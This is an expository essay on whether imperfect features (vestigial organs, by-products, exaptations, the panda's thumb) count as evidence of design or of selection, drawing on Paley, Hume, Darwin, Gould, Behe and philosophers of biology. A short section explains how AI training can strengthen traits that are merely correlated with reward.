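# Design and Selection as Explanations of Imperfect Features

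## What design, selection and imperfection mean

Organisms, machines and trained AI models all have features that do nothing, work badly or get in the way. For example, animals that live in dark caves have small, weak eyes, and language models pick up habits that nobody meant to teach them. Philosophers, biologists and theologians have long argued about what such features show about a thing's origin. Much of the argument is about whether a useless part shows that nobody designed the thing.

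The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that odd and senseless structures were good evidence for evolution. His best-known example was the panda's "thumb", which is an enlarged wrist bone. Paul Nelson, a philosopher and creationist, replied that nobody can call a structure badly designed without first assuming what the designer wanted. SHiPS Resource Center's *The Argument from Design in Evolution* recounts his reply for science teachers.

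A useless part does not by itself rule out a designer. The philosopher Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, describes the tapered tail of an old racing car. The designer added the tail to reduce drag, but the theory behind it was false, and neither this tail nor any of its predecessors ever worked. A useless part may still make some origins more likely than others, depending on what kind of useless part it is and what "designed" means.

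### Two kinds of explanation

A design explanation attributes a feature to an agent who foresaw its effect and made it for that reason. A corkscrew has a spiral because somebody realized that a spiral would grip a cork. A selection explanation attributes a feature to the retention of variants that did better on some criterion, without requiring foresight. Griffiths quotes the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who said that cats have sharp, curved claws to catch mice with. Lorenz meant only that catching mice helped earlier cats with such claws to survive and breed.

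Both explanations can be true of one feature, at different levels. Suppose a breeder wants a dog that can follow a badger down its hole. The breeder keeps the pups with the shortest legs in every litter, and after many generations the breed has short legs. The short legs have a design explanation because the breeder foresaw what they would do and kept them for that reason. But the breeder did not plan the leg's anatomy and knew nothing about the genes that shorten it. The short legs also have a selection explanation, because they arose by chance variation and became common as the breeder kept choosing the dogs that had them. If a weak back comes along with the short legs, it is a side effect that the breeder did not want for any purpose.

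The same part can even have different purposes at the two levels. Griffiths gives the example of pigeon breeders who favour long tails because they wrongly believe that long tails make pigeons fly faster. The tail is for speed as a product of the breeders' choice, but it cannot be for speed as a biological trait, because natural selection acts only on effects that a trait really has. The long tail's real effect is to fool people into thinking it useful, and Griffiths takes that to be its biological function.

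Human craft also involves much selection without foresight. Where technology is simple, toolmakers may try various shapes over many generations. If one shape balances better, people copy it more often and it becomes the norm, perhaps without anyone noticing that balance is the reason. Griffiths treats even deliberate design as a sort of selection, since a designer imagines several options and keeps the one that seems best.

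Unlike natural selection, a designer can give a machine a part that has never done its job. The designer chooses among imagined options in an imagined environment, and may be wrong about them. A trait shaped by selection for a function may stop performing it, but must have performed it at some time. A part carefully shaped for a job that none of its predecessors ever did would therefore suggest a designer with a mistaken theory, contrary to what the opening puzzle leads one to expect.

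### A flaw needs a standard

An imperfect feature is one that falls short of a stated standard, such as a designer's purpose, reproductive success, a written specification or a user's wish. The standard has to be stated because the same feature can do well by one and badly by another. Griffiths cites a gene in house mice that interferes with normal cell division and so gets into more than its share of the sex cells, but is disastrous for mice with two copies. The gene is both a success by the standard of its own spread and a failure by the standard of the mouse's health. Similarly, the racing car's tail failed to reduce drag, but designers went on reproducing it, which made it successful by Griffiths's definition of an artefact's "fitness" as its tendency to get reproduced.

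The function of a part is one natural standard, but "function" has a loose sense and a strict one. A bit of dirt stuck in a pipe may happen to let water through in only one direction, and in the loose sense it then functions as a valve. Nobody put it there to be a valve, though, and it did not stay there because it was one, so nothing has malfunctioned if it washes away. Philosophers reserve the term "proper function" for an effect that helps to explain why the thing is there. A thing keeps its proper function even when it cannot perform it, so a bent corkscrew is still for removing corks, which is why it counts as a bad corkscrew.

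### Four kinds of imperfect feature

Some imperfect features are compromises between several demands, and meet each one less well than they could if it were the only one. Female fruit flies that lay many eggs early in life tend to lay fewer when they are older, because some of the same genes affect egg-laying at both ages. A fly that laid many eggs at both ages would leave more offspring, but no such fly exists for selection to favor.

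A vestigial feature has lost the function for which selection once kept it. The eyes of cave animals are the standard example. They take resources to grow and are useless in the dark, so over generations they shrink and become simpler. The human appendix is another example. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, explain that it once housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose. They call it an adaptation that is no longer adaptive, meaning that past selection produced it although it does not raise fitness now. Reading, by contrast, is highly useful today but did not evolve for its usefulness.

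A by-product is a feature that spread because it was tied to something selected, not because of its own effect. The heart's thumping noise is a by-product, since only the pumping of blood explains why animals have hearts. Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin called such features spandrels in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979).

Finally, a feature may arise for one reason and later acquire another use. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) coined its title word for such features. Biologists had been using "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present role and for features that help now, however they arose, which hid the difference. Feathers may be an exaptation. On one theory, they first spread because they kept animals warm and only later served for flight, though other biologists think they were for flight from the start. An exaptation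 can work very well, as feathers do for flight, but it is an imperfection where its old construction hampers its new use.

One feature can belong under several of these headings, because they describe a feature's history, which can have more than one stage. In an example Griffiths takes from Darwin, some primates bared their teeth to prepare for an attack. Tooth-baring then came to express anger as well, and in humans it only expresses anger. It is a vestige of fighting and an exaptation for communication. It is also plainly useful, so "vestigial" does not mean "useless". By the same reasoning, the appendix would still be a vestige of plant digestion even if it were found to help the immune system.

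### Vestiges defined by their history

Griffiths makes the idea of a lost function exact by specifying how long the function must have added nothing to fitness. A period is evolutionarily significant for a trait if the trait should have shrunk markedly in that time had it contributed nothing to fitness. The length of this period depends on the population size and the mutation rate at the genes that control the trait, because enough variants must appear for the trait to shrink. A trait that once had some function F is a vestige with respect to F if doing F has added nothing to its bearers' fitness for at least an evolutionarily significant period. It is a vestige outright if this is true of all its past functions.

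How long a trait takes to become a vestige depends on mutations and the number of animals, so the same trait can be a vestige in one population and not in another. An organ can become a vestige while remaining intact, either because it has a new job or because the mutations that would have shrunk it never occurred. An organ keeps its function when a short change in the environment leaves it idle.

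Griffiths gives proper function a matching definition. F is a proper function of a trait if explaining the trait's present frequency by recent selection requires mentioning F as something that made the trait's bearers fitter. The trait need not have become more common. In the hawk-dove model of animal conflict, "hawks" fight hard over resources and "doves" back down. When hawks enter a population of doves, the share of doves falls, then settles. Backing down still has the function of avoiding injury, because avoiding injury keeps the doves from disappearing.

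Peter Godfrey-Smith gave a similar account in 1994, which *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) quotes in full. Godfrey-Smith treats a type of organ, such as the heart, as a family whose members copy properties from earlier members. A heart has the function of pumping if it belongs to such a family, if the members are parts of real biological systems, and if hearts exist now partly because past hearts succeeded under selection "in the recent past" by pumping. Those hearts must have pumped because of the properties they copied, and their pumping must have made the animals that contained them fitter. Once recent selection no longer maintains an organ for an effect, that effect is no longer its function. Griffiths is slightly more lenient, since he also counts selection that would have acted if mutations had not been unusually rare.

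Both require recent selection because traits were often first selected for something other than their present function. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs some eels use to stun prey may have begun as organs for sensing it. Also, if any past selection were enough to give an organ a function, the appendix would always keep its digestive function, and no organ could become vestigial.

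Schwartz objects that a useful trait can persist without recent selection for the useful effect. There may be no heritable variation for selection to act on, or the inferior variants may die for some other reason. Suppose some birds are born with feathers that are worse for both flight and warmth. If they die of cold before they ever try to fly, recent selection has maintained good feathers for warmth, and on the strict account flight is not what the feathers are for. The Syk gene in mice is a real example of this problem. When researchers disabled it to study its part in the development of certain immune cells, most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because blood vessels need the gene too.

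Schwartz proposes instead that a trait has function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and if it has recently helped its bearers to survive and reproduce by doing F. Godfrey-Smith had recognised and accepted the difficulty that, if a function is supposed to explain why a trait is still here, a claim about function could be false. Schwartz's version is easier to apply, because biologists can more often observe that an organ helps than show that selection has recently acted on it. On any of the three accounts, calling a part vestigial is a claim about its past, which biologists cannot settle just by inspecting the part as it is now.

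### Selection of and selection for

By-products also require a distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1984), in *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory*, illustrates it with his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of plastic discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When the cylinder is shaken, the smallest balls fall to the lowest level, the next smallest stop one level up, and so on. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are black, so every ball that reaches the bottom is small and black. There has been selection *of* small balls and, equally, *of* black balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because the holes let balls through by size, regardless of colour.

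*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) gives general definitions of "selection for" and "selection of". There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it are fitter, on average, than those without it, whatever the cause.

To distinguish selection for a trait from selection of a trait that accompanies it, one asks what would happen if the traits were separated. A small white ball would still reach the bottom, but a large black one would not. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) applies this test to the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. A warm, light coat would still have spread, but a cold, heavy one would not, so selection was for warmth and the weight came with it. Artiga points out that the test works only if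 the two properties can be separated. Nothing can be red without being coloured, so it makes no sense to ask whether a process that sorts out red balls selects for redness rather than colour.

A little arithmetic shows how selection can spread a trait that does harm. Suppose antelopes are either fast or slow, and either resistant or vulnerable to some disease, with these fitness scores:

| | Resistant | Vulnerable |
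|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | 2 | 1 |

Resistance adds one point at either speed. If speed and resistance vary independently, with a share *p* of fast animals and *q* of slow ones, resistant animals average 4*p* + 2*q* and vulnerable ones 3*p* + *q*. The difference is *p* + *q*, which is 1, so resistance spreads. Now suppose the genes for speed also cause vulnerability, so that every antelope is either fast and vulnerable or slow and resistant. Vulnerable animals then score 3 and resistant ones 2, so vulnerability spreads. This is selection of vulnerability but not selection for it, because vulnerability spreads only through its link to speed.

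The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that nature could provide a basis for such a distinction, since natural selection has no mind to prefer one of two linked traits over the other. Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and causes do not need a mind behind them. Fodor grants that the toy's mechanism determines what it sorts for. Mechanisms in the wild can determine which trait is selected for in the same way, and biologists have good evidence, for instance, of selection for DDT resistance in farm pests.

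Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, makes a better objection, that the toy makes selection look like a filter. Luque replaces it with a computer game in which no ball is ever removed. Each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one. Starting from one of each, five generations produce 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, so blue rises from half of the total to 88 per cent. The distinction between selection "of" and selection "for" still holds in the game. Selection requires some variants to gain on others, but it does not require any to die.

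### How people train AI models

Training an AI model likewise strengthens some behaviours relative to others. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. People write a specification, which may be a loss, a reward, a set of tests or written rules, but they don't choose the weights individually. An optimisation process searches for weights that do well on that specification.

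A loss is a number that measures how bad the network's output is. Gradient descent is the usual method for lowering it. For each weight, the method works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − *η* × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The process repeats this step a vast number of times, without using any information about the finished network.

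Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model reads a huge body of text and learns to predict each next word or piece of a word. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Reinforcement learning commonly comes later. The model produces sample outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Often a whole output gets a single score, so other traits that high-scoring outputs tend to share can become more probable too. If correct answers happen to be wordier, the model may grow wordier even though nobody rewarded length. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls these "hitchhiker traits", meaning traits that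 the reward does not explicitly target but that undergo selection during training, like the black balls in Sober's toy.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. When the reward depends only on the answer, training can strengthen reasoning steps that help produce a correct answer, and also phrases that merely tend to appear alongside correct answers.

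## Whether classical design arguments expected flawless work

The most famous argument that living things had a designer does not assume that they are flawless. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath and asking how it came to be there. He might answer that a stone had lain there forever, but that answer would not work for a watch, because its parts plainly work together to tell the time.

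### Paley's watch

Paley begins with the mechanism of a watch. A coiled spring pulls a chain, the chain turns a series of wheels, and the wheels move a pointer at a steady rate. If the parts had a different shape, size or order, the watch would either not move or not tell the time. The materials also suit their use. The wheels are brass, which does not rust, and the face has a glass cover, so the owner can see the hour without opening the case. Paley infers that somebody understood how the parts would work and made them for that purpose. He finds the same fit between parts and use in the eye. A fish's lens, for example, is rounder than a land animal's, as the laws of optics require for light that arrives through water. He concludes that the eye must also have had a maker.

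Living things, unlike watches, have parents, so Paley imagines a watch containing machinery that builds another watch. The first watch causes the second only in the sense that a stream grinds corn by turning a mill it did not plan. Tracing the watch back through any number of parent watches never reaches whoever planned the mechanism, and Paley thinks a watch that could reproduce would take even more skill to make.

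In his first chapter, Paley answers two objections about imperfection. The first is that the watch might often go wrong and seldom be exactly right. Paley replies that "it is not necessary that a machine be perfect" to show what it is for, and still less to show that it had a maker. The second is that some parts might have no discoverable function. If removing such a part stops the watch, he argues, the part was useful, even if nobody knows how. If the watch runs on as before, the part was superfluous, but the other parts are still just as good evidence of a maker.

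Paley later made the same point about animals. Experimenters had removed the spleens of dogs without obvious harm. He suspected that they had not watched the dogs closely or long enough, since a dog might grow fat and still have lost some ability. His suspicion was reasonable, because the spleen filters the blood and helps to fight infection. But his argument did not depend on the spleen having a use, since even a useless spleen would not weaken the evidence from the eye.

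Paley could be untroubled by flaws because he separated the question of whether a thing had a maker from the question of how good the maker was. Flaws have "little or no weight" on the first question, but they do matter to the second. Paley accepts that anyone defending the maker's skill must point to poor materials or some unavoidable difficulty in the work or, failing that, to so much excellent work by the same maker that a hidden obstacle becomes a likelier explanation than incompetence.

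Paley recognises that an all-powerful God should meet no obstacles and could simply have given animals sight, without lenses, nerves and a film at the back of the eye. Contrivance, he admits, is "the refuge of imperfection". His answer is that God chose to work within fixed general laws because people can recognise wisdom only in the way a maker fits means to ends. He compares this to one being laying down the rules and supplying the materials, then leaving a second being to make a world out of them. The second being, like even a very good human engineer, would have to make compromises. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a critic can ask why God did not choose laws that would have made the compromises unnecessary.

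### Hume's objections

In *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the Scottish philosopher David Hume had already examined what a flawed world could show about its maker. One of his characters, Cleanthes, defends the design argument on the principle that like effects have like causes. He argues that the world resembles a machine, so its cause must resemble a human mind. The sceptic Philo accepts this principle in Part V but draws conclusions from it that are unwelcome to Cleanthes.

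Philo first points out that the world, as far as anyone can see, is finite, so it cannot prove an infinite maker. It cannot prove a perfect one either. People who already believe in a perfect God can attribute the world's apparent faults to their own ignorance, but Cleanthes is trying to learn what God is like from the world, so he has to treat the faults as real. People also cannot easily judge the world's quality, because they have no other world to compare it with. A peasant who had heard no poem but the *Aeneid* could not say whether it was faultless, or even how it ranked among poems.

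The ship example would apply even if the world were perfect. Someone who admires a fine ship will think highly of the carpenter, but may then discover that he was "a stupid mechanic" who copied a design others had improved over centuries of trial and error. Similarly, a maker of worlds might have botched many before making this one. Excellent work therefore doesn't establish that its maker was excellent. The example also comes close to explaining the ship by selection.

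Philo adds that many people usually work together to build a ship, so the argument cannot establish that there is only one God. For all Cleanthes can show, this world could be the first attempt of an infant deity who abandoned it in shame.

Cleanthes replies that Philo's suppositions, however wild, all still involve a designer, and that this is enough of a foundation for religion. He is right against the objections of Part V, because an incompetent deity is still a deity, just as Paley's bad watch is still a watch. Philo does attack the inference to a designer elsewhere, with an objection that doesn't depend on flaws. He suggests that the world is more like an animal or a plant than a machine and may have grown from something like a seed.

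Part XI is about the maker's goodness. Cleanthes proposes a God who is wise and kind but of limited power, and who sometimes has to accept a small evil to avoid a greater one. Philo replies that trade-offs among the parts do not excuse a maker who was free to choose the whole design. He asks Cleanthes to imagine a house that is noisy, dark, and always too hot or too cold. The architect explains that moving any one door or window would only make matters worse. Even if this is true, the visitor will still blame the architect, who could have drawn a better plan for the whole house.

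Philo also distinguishes what is consistent with a good God from what is evidence for one. Someone already sure that a good and powerful being made the world might be surprised by its suffering but could assume there were reasons for it, whereas nobody without that belief would ever infer it from observing the world. Philo's argument in Part XI therefore blocks the inference to a good maker without proving that no good maker exists. He thinks it most probable that the source of everything is indifferent to good and evil.

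Philo traces most suffering to four causes: animals feel pain when a loss of pleasure would have been enough to make them act, the world runs on general laws without exceptions, each species has barely the abilities it needs, and the workmanship is inaccurate. This inaccuracy lets useful things run to excess, as when winds become hurricanes. But he also says that nearly every part of the world seems to serve some purpose, so his complaint is mainly about bad adjustment, not useless organs.

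Hume and Paley thus agree that a flaw is much stronger evidence against a maker's quality than against a maker's existence. They disagree about how much quality the evidence supports. Paley still thought it showed a good God, but he required less than theologians traditionally had. The encyclopedia article *Natural Theology or Evidences of the Existence and Attributes of the Deity* calls this a "tactical retreat". He required only that organisms show a single plan and that God's designs be beneficial in the clear majority of cases.

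### The premise that a designer would make no flaws

To get from a flaw to the absence of a designer, one needs a further premise about what the designer would do. Nelson (1996), in *The Role of Theology in Current Evolutionary Reasoning*, finds it in Gould's writing and sets out the argument as follows:

1. A feature of an organism came either from a wise creator or from evolution.
2. If it came from a wise creator, it should be perfect.
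3. It is not perfect.
4. Therefore it came from evolution.

Paley would have rejected the second step. It is plausible only if the designer is wise, all-powerful, benevolent and free to start afresh. A wise maker might lack the power to do better, and a wise and powerful one might not care how well the animal lives. Even a wise, powerful and kind maker might have to alter an existing animal, with clumsy results. Critics of design often mention the freedom to start afresh. Gould wrote of an engineer "starting from scratch". The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that no sensible designer free to begin on "a clean drawing board" would have made a flatfish, whose skull twists as it grows so that one eye moves round to join the other on the upper side.

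Some natural theologians came close to expecting flawless work. The naturalist John Ray, in *The Wisdom of God Manifested in the Works of the Creation* (1691), maintained that the human body has nothing missing and nothing to spare. But he did not think every individual creature comes out right. He adopted the philosopher Ralph Cudworth's idea that God leaves the forming of plants and animals to a lesser, unthinking agent in nature. Cudworth thought this explained why some come out defective. Leibniz believed God had created the best of all possible worlds, but he meant the world as a whole, and thought the best whole might need parts that were bad in themselves.

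In *Darwinian Naturalism, Theism, and Biological Design*, Shanahan (1997) argues that the premise that a designer would make only perfect organisms has no support, even if the designer is an all-powerful God. Theists do not believe that everything in the world is perfect, and a perfect being need not want only perfect creatures. It is also unclear what a perfect organism would be. By the usual measures of adaptation, it would live forever and produce offspring at an infinite rate, which is impossible. There might be at most one perfect form, in which case a God who wanted many kinds of creatures would have to make imperfect ones.

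Shanahan's points count against a demand for perfection, but less against the more modest premise that a capable and kind designer would avoid a flaw if doing so made nothing else worse. Shanahan replies that nobody knows all the effects of removing a flaw, since a change that improved one animal might make the living world as a whole worse. That may be true, but it repeats the architect's defence, and Hume's answer still applies. He argued that unknown reasons may protect a belief in a good designer but cannot be evidence for one.

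### Darwin on useless and reused parts

Charles Darwin was more interested in what useless organs resemble. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) lists many "rudimentary" organs, which are small, undeveloped versions of organs that work in other animals. Some whales have teeth before birth but none as adults. Unborn calves have upper teeth that never break through the gums. Some beetles have wings under fused wing-cases, so they can never fly. In some groups of beetles, two species are nearly identical except that one has full wings and the other has scraps of membrane in the same place, which are clearly wings too.

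Naturalists usually explained rudimentary organs by saying that God had created them "for the sake of symmetry" or to complete the scheme of nature. Darwin objected that this only restates the fact. Nobody, he argued, would accept symmetry with the planets' paths around the sun as an explanation of why moons orbit planets. A well-known physiologist had suggested that rudimentary organs get rid of surplus matter. Darwin answered that a fast-growing calf can hardly benefit from throwing away the phosphate in its rudimentary teeth. He also noted that imperfect nails sometimes grow on the stumps of amputated fingers. He could no more believe that the tiny nails on a manatee's fin grew to get rid of horny matter than that these nails did.

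Descent from earlier species would explain the beetle's scraps of membrane as an inheritance from ancestors that flew. Darwin thought that organs shrank mainly through disuse, but biologists no longer think that animals inherit the effects of disuse. The argument for common ancestry depends only on the inheritance of the organ itself.

Darwin compares rudimentary organs to letters that people still write in a word but no longer pronounce. The *k* in "knight" is silent today, but it is a clue to the word's origin because English speakers once pronounced it. A single silent letter can mislead, however. Writers added the *b* to "debt" to show its connection with the Latin *debitum*, though English speakers had never pronounced it. So the case for ancestry rests less on any one useless organ than on how such organs are distributed. They repeatedly occur in animals whose close relatives have working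 versions, and naturalists had found them as helpful in classifying species as organs of great importance to the animal's life.

Darwin's 1862 book on orchids is about parts that work. According to Darwin Online's *Fertilisation of Orchids (1862 and 1877)*, he used these flowers to show that natural selection could produce Paley's sort of contrivance without God's involvement. Orchids have elaborate devices for attaching pollen to visiting insects, and Darwin argued that these are mostly ordinary flower parts altered for new uses. He compared them to a machine built from slightly altered old wheels, springs and pulleys. Every part now serves the machine's purpose, although the parts were not originally made for it.

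The bog orchid shows how roundabout the results of selection can be. An orchid's lip starts out at the top of the flower, and in most species the flower twists half a turn, which brings the lip to the bottom. The bog orchid's flower twists a full turn, which returns the lip to the top, where it would have been with no twist at all. Darwin supposed that selection increased the twist because plants with slightly more of it happened to appear and plants with slightly less did not.

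In the same book, Darwin warned against calling parts useless too quickly. He found that many small details of orchid flowers, which a casual observer would think trivial, were essential for moving pollen. Paley had said much the same about the spleen.

### What Darwin was arguing against

Darwin wrote that rudimentary organs are a "strange difficulty" for "the ordinary doctrine of creation", which held that God had created each species separately, in more or less its present form. That doctrine is much narrower than the claim that living things had a designer. Shanahan points out that a theist can believe that God set up the laws of nature and let species evolve under them, and can then explain the flaws as Darwin did.

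Nelson objects that most present-day creationists do not hold the ordinary doctrine either. They think that God created a number of basic types, which have since changed within limits. In 1983, the creationists Wayne Frair and Percival Davis accepted that the eyes of blind cave fish are true vestiges and attributed them to harmful mutations. Another creationist, Hendrik Murris, proposed that some birds became flightless through a gene variant that prevents flight in birds with two copies. On an island without predators, such birds would survive, and eventually the whole population might be flightless. Nelson grants that this approach has limits, since most vestigial structures seem to connect groups that these creationists say are unrelated, and they cannot explain the layout of the human retina as a recent decline.

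Nelson's objection to assuming what the designer wanted applies to the claim that a wise God would never make a useless tooth. But Darwin's second argument doesn't assume this. Common descent gives a reason to expect useless wings in the relatives of flying beetles, while separate creation gives none, whatever the creator's character, unless somebody adds one. "For the sake of symmetry" was an attempt to add one, but Darwin objected that it explained nothing.

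### The reply that design need not be optimal

Modern advocates of intelligent design usually go further than Paley and decline to describe the designer's character. The biochemist Michael Behe argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that some systems in cells are "irreducibly complex", meaning they stop working if any part is missing, and that such systems are very unlikely to have evolved step by step. Behe answered the objection about bad design by saying that a designer who can do better does not always want to. He pointed out that manufacturers make some products to wear out, and that he did not give his own children the best toys for fear of spoiling them. He added that an odd feature might be there for variety, for show, or for an undiscovered practical purpose.

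In *Reply to my critics* (2001), Behe also uses "design" to mean only that intelligence played a part somewhere in a thing's history. A shopper can see that somebody designed a rag doll, even if the label says "hand-sewn" and a machine sewed it. Behe thinks the designer of life was probably God, but he allows that the design hypothesis alone leaves room for a chain of designers, or for several working together. He accepts these possibilities, which Philo had used to embarrass Cleanthes.

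A critic writing for the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, answers that if people can recognise design by looking, they can also recognise bad design, as they do when they sue companies over it. The critic's examples include the human spine and birth canal. This is a fair reply to anyone who praises the designer's skill but calls the faults beyond human judgement. It does not count against the existence of a designer, since people who sue over a badly designed car believe that somebody designed it. They also know what a car is for, which makes its faults easier to judge.

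If the designer might want anything, as Behe's reply allows, then a good eye, a bad eye and no eye at all fit the design hypothesis equally well, and it makes no predictions. In *Philosophical Objections to Intelligent Design* (reposted in 2016), Behe reports that the US National Academy of Sciences rejected intelligent design as untestable and that the biologist Jerry Coyne made a similar charge. But biologists also often say that nature's imperfections refute creation, and Nelson quotes Sober's observation that they cannot claim both, because no evidence can refute an untestable hypothesis. The two charges are consistent only if they are aimed at different hypotheses. Flaws can count against the hypothesis of an all-powerful, kind designer who made each species afresh, since such a designer would probably have made some things differently, but no evidence can contradict the hypothesis of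 a designer with no stated powers or aims.

Behe answers that fewer people would accept design if research showed that natural selection, or some other unintelligent process, could produce irreducibly complex systems. Such research would be a real test of his claim about the limits of evolution, but it would not show what a designer would make.

If a designer's aims are unknown, well-made features cannot be evidence for the designer either. Nelson accepts this consequence. According to the SHiPS Resource Center, he thinks natural theologians were wrong to treat well-made organs as proof of God, because they too claimed to know what God intended.

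## What a flaw can show about where a thing came from

Stephen Jay Gould thought that clumsy organs proved evolution, and his favourite example was the giant panda's thumb. The thumb is weak evidence about what God would do, because it is hard to see how a flaw could count against a designer if nobody knows what the designer wanted. It is much better evidence that pandas share ancestors with other bears.

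### The panda's thumb

Giant pandas are bears that eat almost nothing but bamboo. In *The Panda's Thumb*, Gould (1980) recalls watching two of them at the Washington Zoo. They sat upright and stripped the leaves off bamboo stalks by passing each stalk between a flexible thumb and the other fingers. Gould counted five fingers besides the thumb, instead of four.

The anatomist Dwight Davis had already identified the sixth digit as an enlarged wrist bone, the radial sesamoid. The panda's true thumb lies alongside the other four fingers. The panda's ancestors had used it for running and clawing, and Gould thought it had become too specialised to turn into a grasping thumb. The panda had to use a wrist bone instead, which he called "a somewhat clumsy, but quite workable, solution".

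Gould thought excellent organs were poor evidence for evolution. A gull's wing is so good for flying that God might have made it exactly as it is, so it reveals nothing about its history. He found better evidence in organs built from unlikely parts. "Odd arrangements and funny solutions are the proof of evolution," he wrote, because a sensible God would never have chosen them.

Dilley (2023), in *God, Gould, and the Panda's Thumb*, applies to the thumb much the same argument that Nelson found in Gould's writing. The first premise is that an all-powerful creator would have made the thumb ideal for its main job in the panda's present surroundings. The second is that the thumb is not ideal for that job. It follows that no such creator made it. If the only alternative is that the thumb evolved from a similar structure in an ancestor, it must have evolved.

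The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise is open to doubt. For example, the choice between an all-powerful creator and evolution leaves out a designer of limited power and a God who made pandas through evolution. Dilley works at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. He does not claim that evolution is false if this argument fails, since he accepts that some of the case for evolution has nothing to do with God.

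### How well the thumb works

Gould offered little evidence for the second premise. He relied on Davis, who had studied the anatomy of a dead panda and had not measured how well a living one handles bamboo. Gould himself was amazed at how deftly the pandas in the zoo used their hands. Nelson and Dilley quote the zoologist George Schaller, whose team published the first major study of wild pandas in 1985. The team reported that pandas hold bamboo stems very precisely, as if with forceps, and eat with quick, economical movements.

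In *CT examination of the manipulation system in the giant panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca)*, Endo, Hayashi and colleagues (1999) used scans to build three-dimensional images of the hand's bones and muscles. They found that the false thumb moves as one unit with a neighbouring wrist bone and the palm bone of the true thumb. When the panda grasps an object, this unit bends strongly at the wrist until the false thumb is parallel with a bone on the far side of the hand. The fingers then close over the object, and two well-developed muscles wrap around it and hold it in place. In a shorter paper that year, which Dilley quotes, Endo's team called the grip one of the most extraordinary in mammalian evolution.

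In a later, less favourable assessment, *Earliest giant panda false thumb suggests conflicting demands for locomotion and feeding*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2022) describe the false thumb as a passive stop that the fingers press against. They judge the panda's grip to be far less effective than ours because a human thumb can bend and move independently of the other fingers. But the panda's grip is tight enough to hold a stem while its jaws twist and tear at it, and they think this matters more to a panda than picking up large bundles. They also reject one detail of Endo's account, the role of the bone on the far side of the hand, because a photograph of a panda gripping a thick stem shows that this bone plays no part.

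Wang and colleagues also describe a false thumb, or radial sesamoid, from Yunnan, in southern China, that belonged to an early panda called *Ailurarctos* and is six to seven million years old. It is 42 millimetres long, compared with 31 to 39 in living pandas, although *Ailurarctos* was a smaller animal. The false thumb has since gained an inward hook at the tip but has not grown longer, even though a longer one could hold more bamboo.

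The panda's false thumb may be short because pandas also walk on it. Bears put their palms flat on the ground, so a longer bone would stick out underneath and get in the way. In living pandas, the outer surface of the bone is flattened and covered by a fleshy pad, which suggests that it carries weight. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with earlier pandas depends on a single fossil bone from *Ailurarctos*, and few panda fossils survive from the millions of years in between.

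If Wang and colleagues are right, the panda's thumb is poor by human standards but may be about as good as a flat-footed bear can have. Whether it is imperfect therefore depends on what we compare it with. Nelson illustrates this difficulty with hypothetical scores. If an ideal panda would score 50 for its design and real pandas score 30, then real pandas achieve 0.6 of the ideal. But nobody knows the ideal score because, as Shanahan argued, it is unclear what a perfect organism would be.

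A critic can also judge a part by the wrong job. Nelson's example is a marine turtle's flippers, which look badly designed for digging a nest in the sand but work well in the sea, where the turtle spends most of its life. Almost any part will seem the best possible if one assumes enough limits on what was possible. For example, if one assumes that an electric clock must take its timing from the mains, it cannot be steadier than the mains.

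The walking problem, however, is only a partial answer to Gould. It explains why a bear's descendants would end up with a short false thumb, but an all-powerful creator did not have to start with a bear. Hume's architect similarly excused the faults of a house he had been free to plan as he liked.

The panda's gut might have been a better example for Gould. Pandas have kept the short gut of their meat-eating ancestors, and Wang and colleagues report that it absorbs less than a fifth of the digestible dry matter in their food. A panda makes up for this by eating for about fifteen hours a day, consuming as much as 45 kilograms of bamboo. Here, at least, biologists have measured the shortfall, but anyone using it as evidence against a designer would still need to know that the designer wanted pandas to digest bamboo efficiently.

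### What God would have done

The first premise is a claim of that sort, and Dilley's main objection is that Gould never defends it. Many of the people Gould was arguing with had reasons to reject it. Most present-day young-Earth creationists believe that nature deteriorated after the first humans disobeyed God, so they expect some animals to be badly suited to their surroundings. Dilley says that Gould's argument gives people who hold this belief no reason to change their minds, though he doesn't say the belief is true.

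Louis Agassiz, a nineteenth-century naturalist and leading opponent of evolution, thought that each species expressed an idea in God's mind. He believed God kept useless organs, such as the breasts of male mammals, to preserve the plan of the whole group. Darwin's complaint about symmetry applies to this view, but the existence of useless organs does not contradict it.

These replies defend belief in a creator but explain very little. A general decline in nature might explain weak thumbs, but not thumbs made from wrist bones. Evolution from a bear accounts for both the odd use of a wrist bone and the limited grip.

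Gould's premise is also hard to reconcile with his own view that science deals with facts about the world, religion deals with meaning and moral value, and the two do not overlap. As Dilley points out, an argument about wrist bones that depends on what God would do mixes the two.

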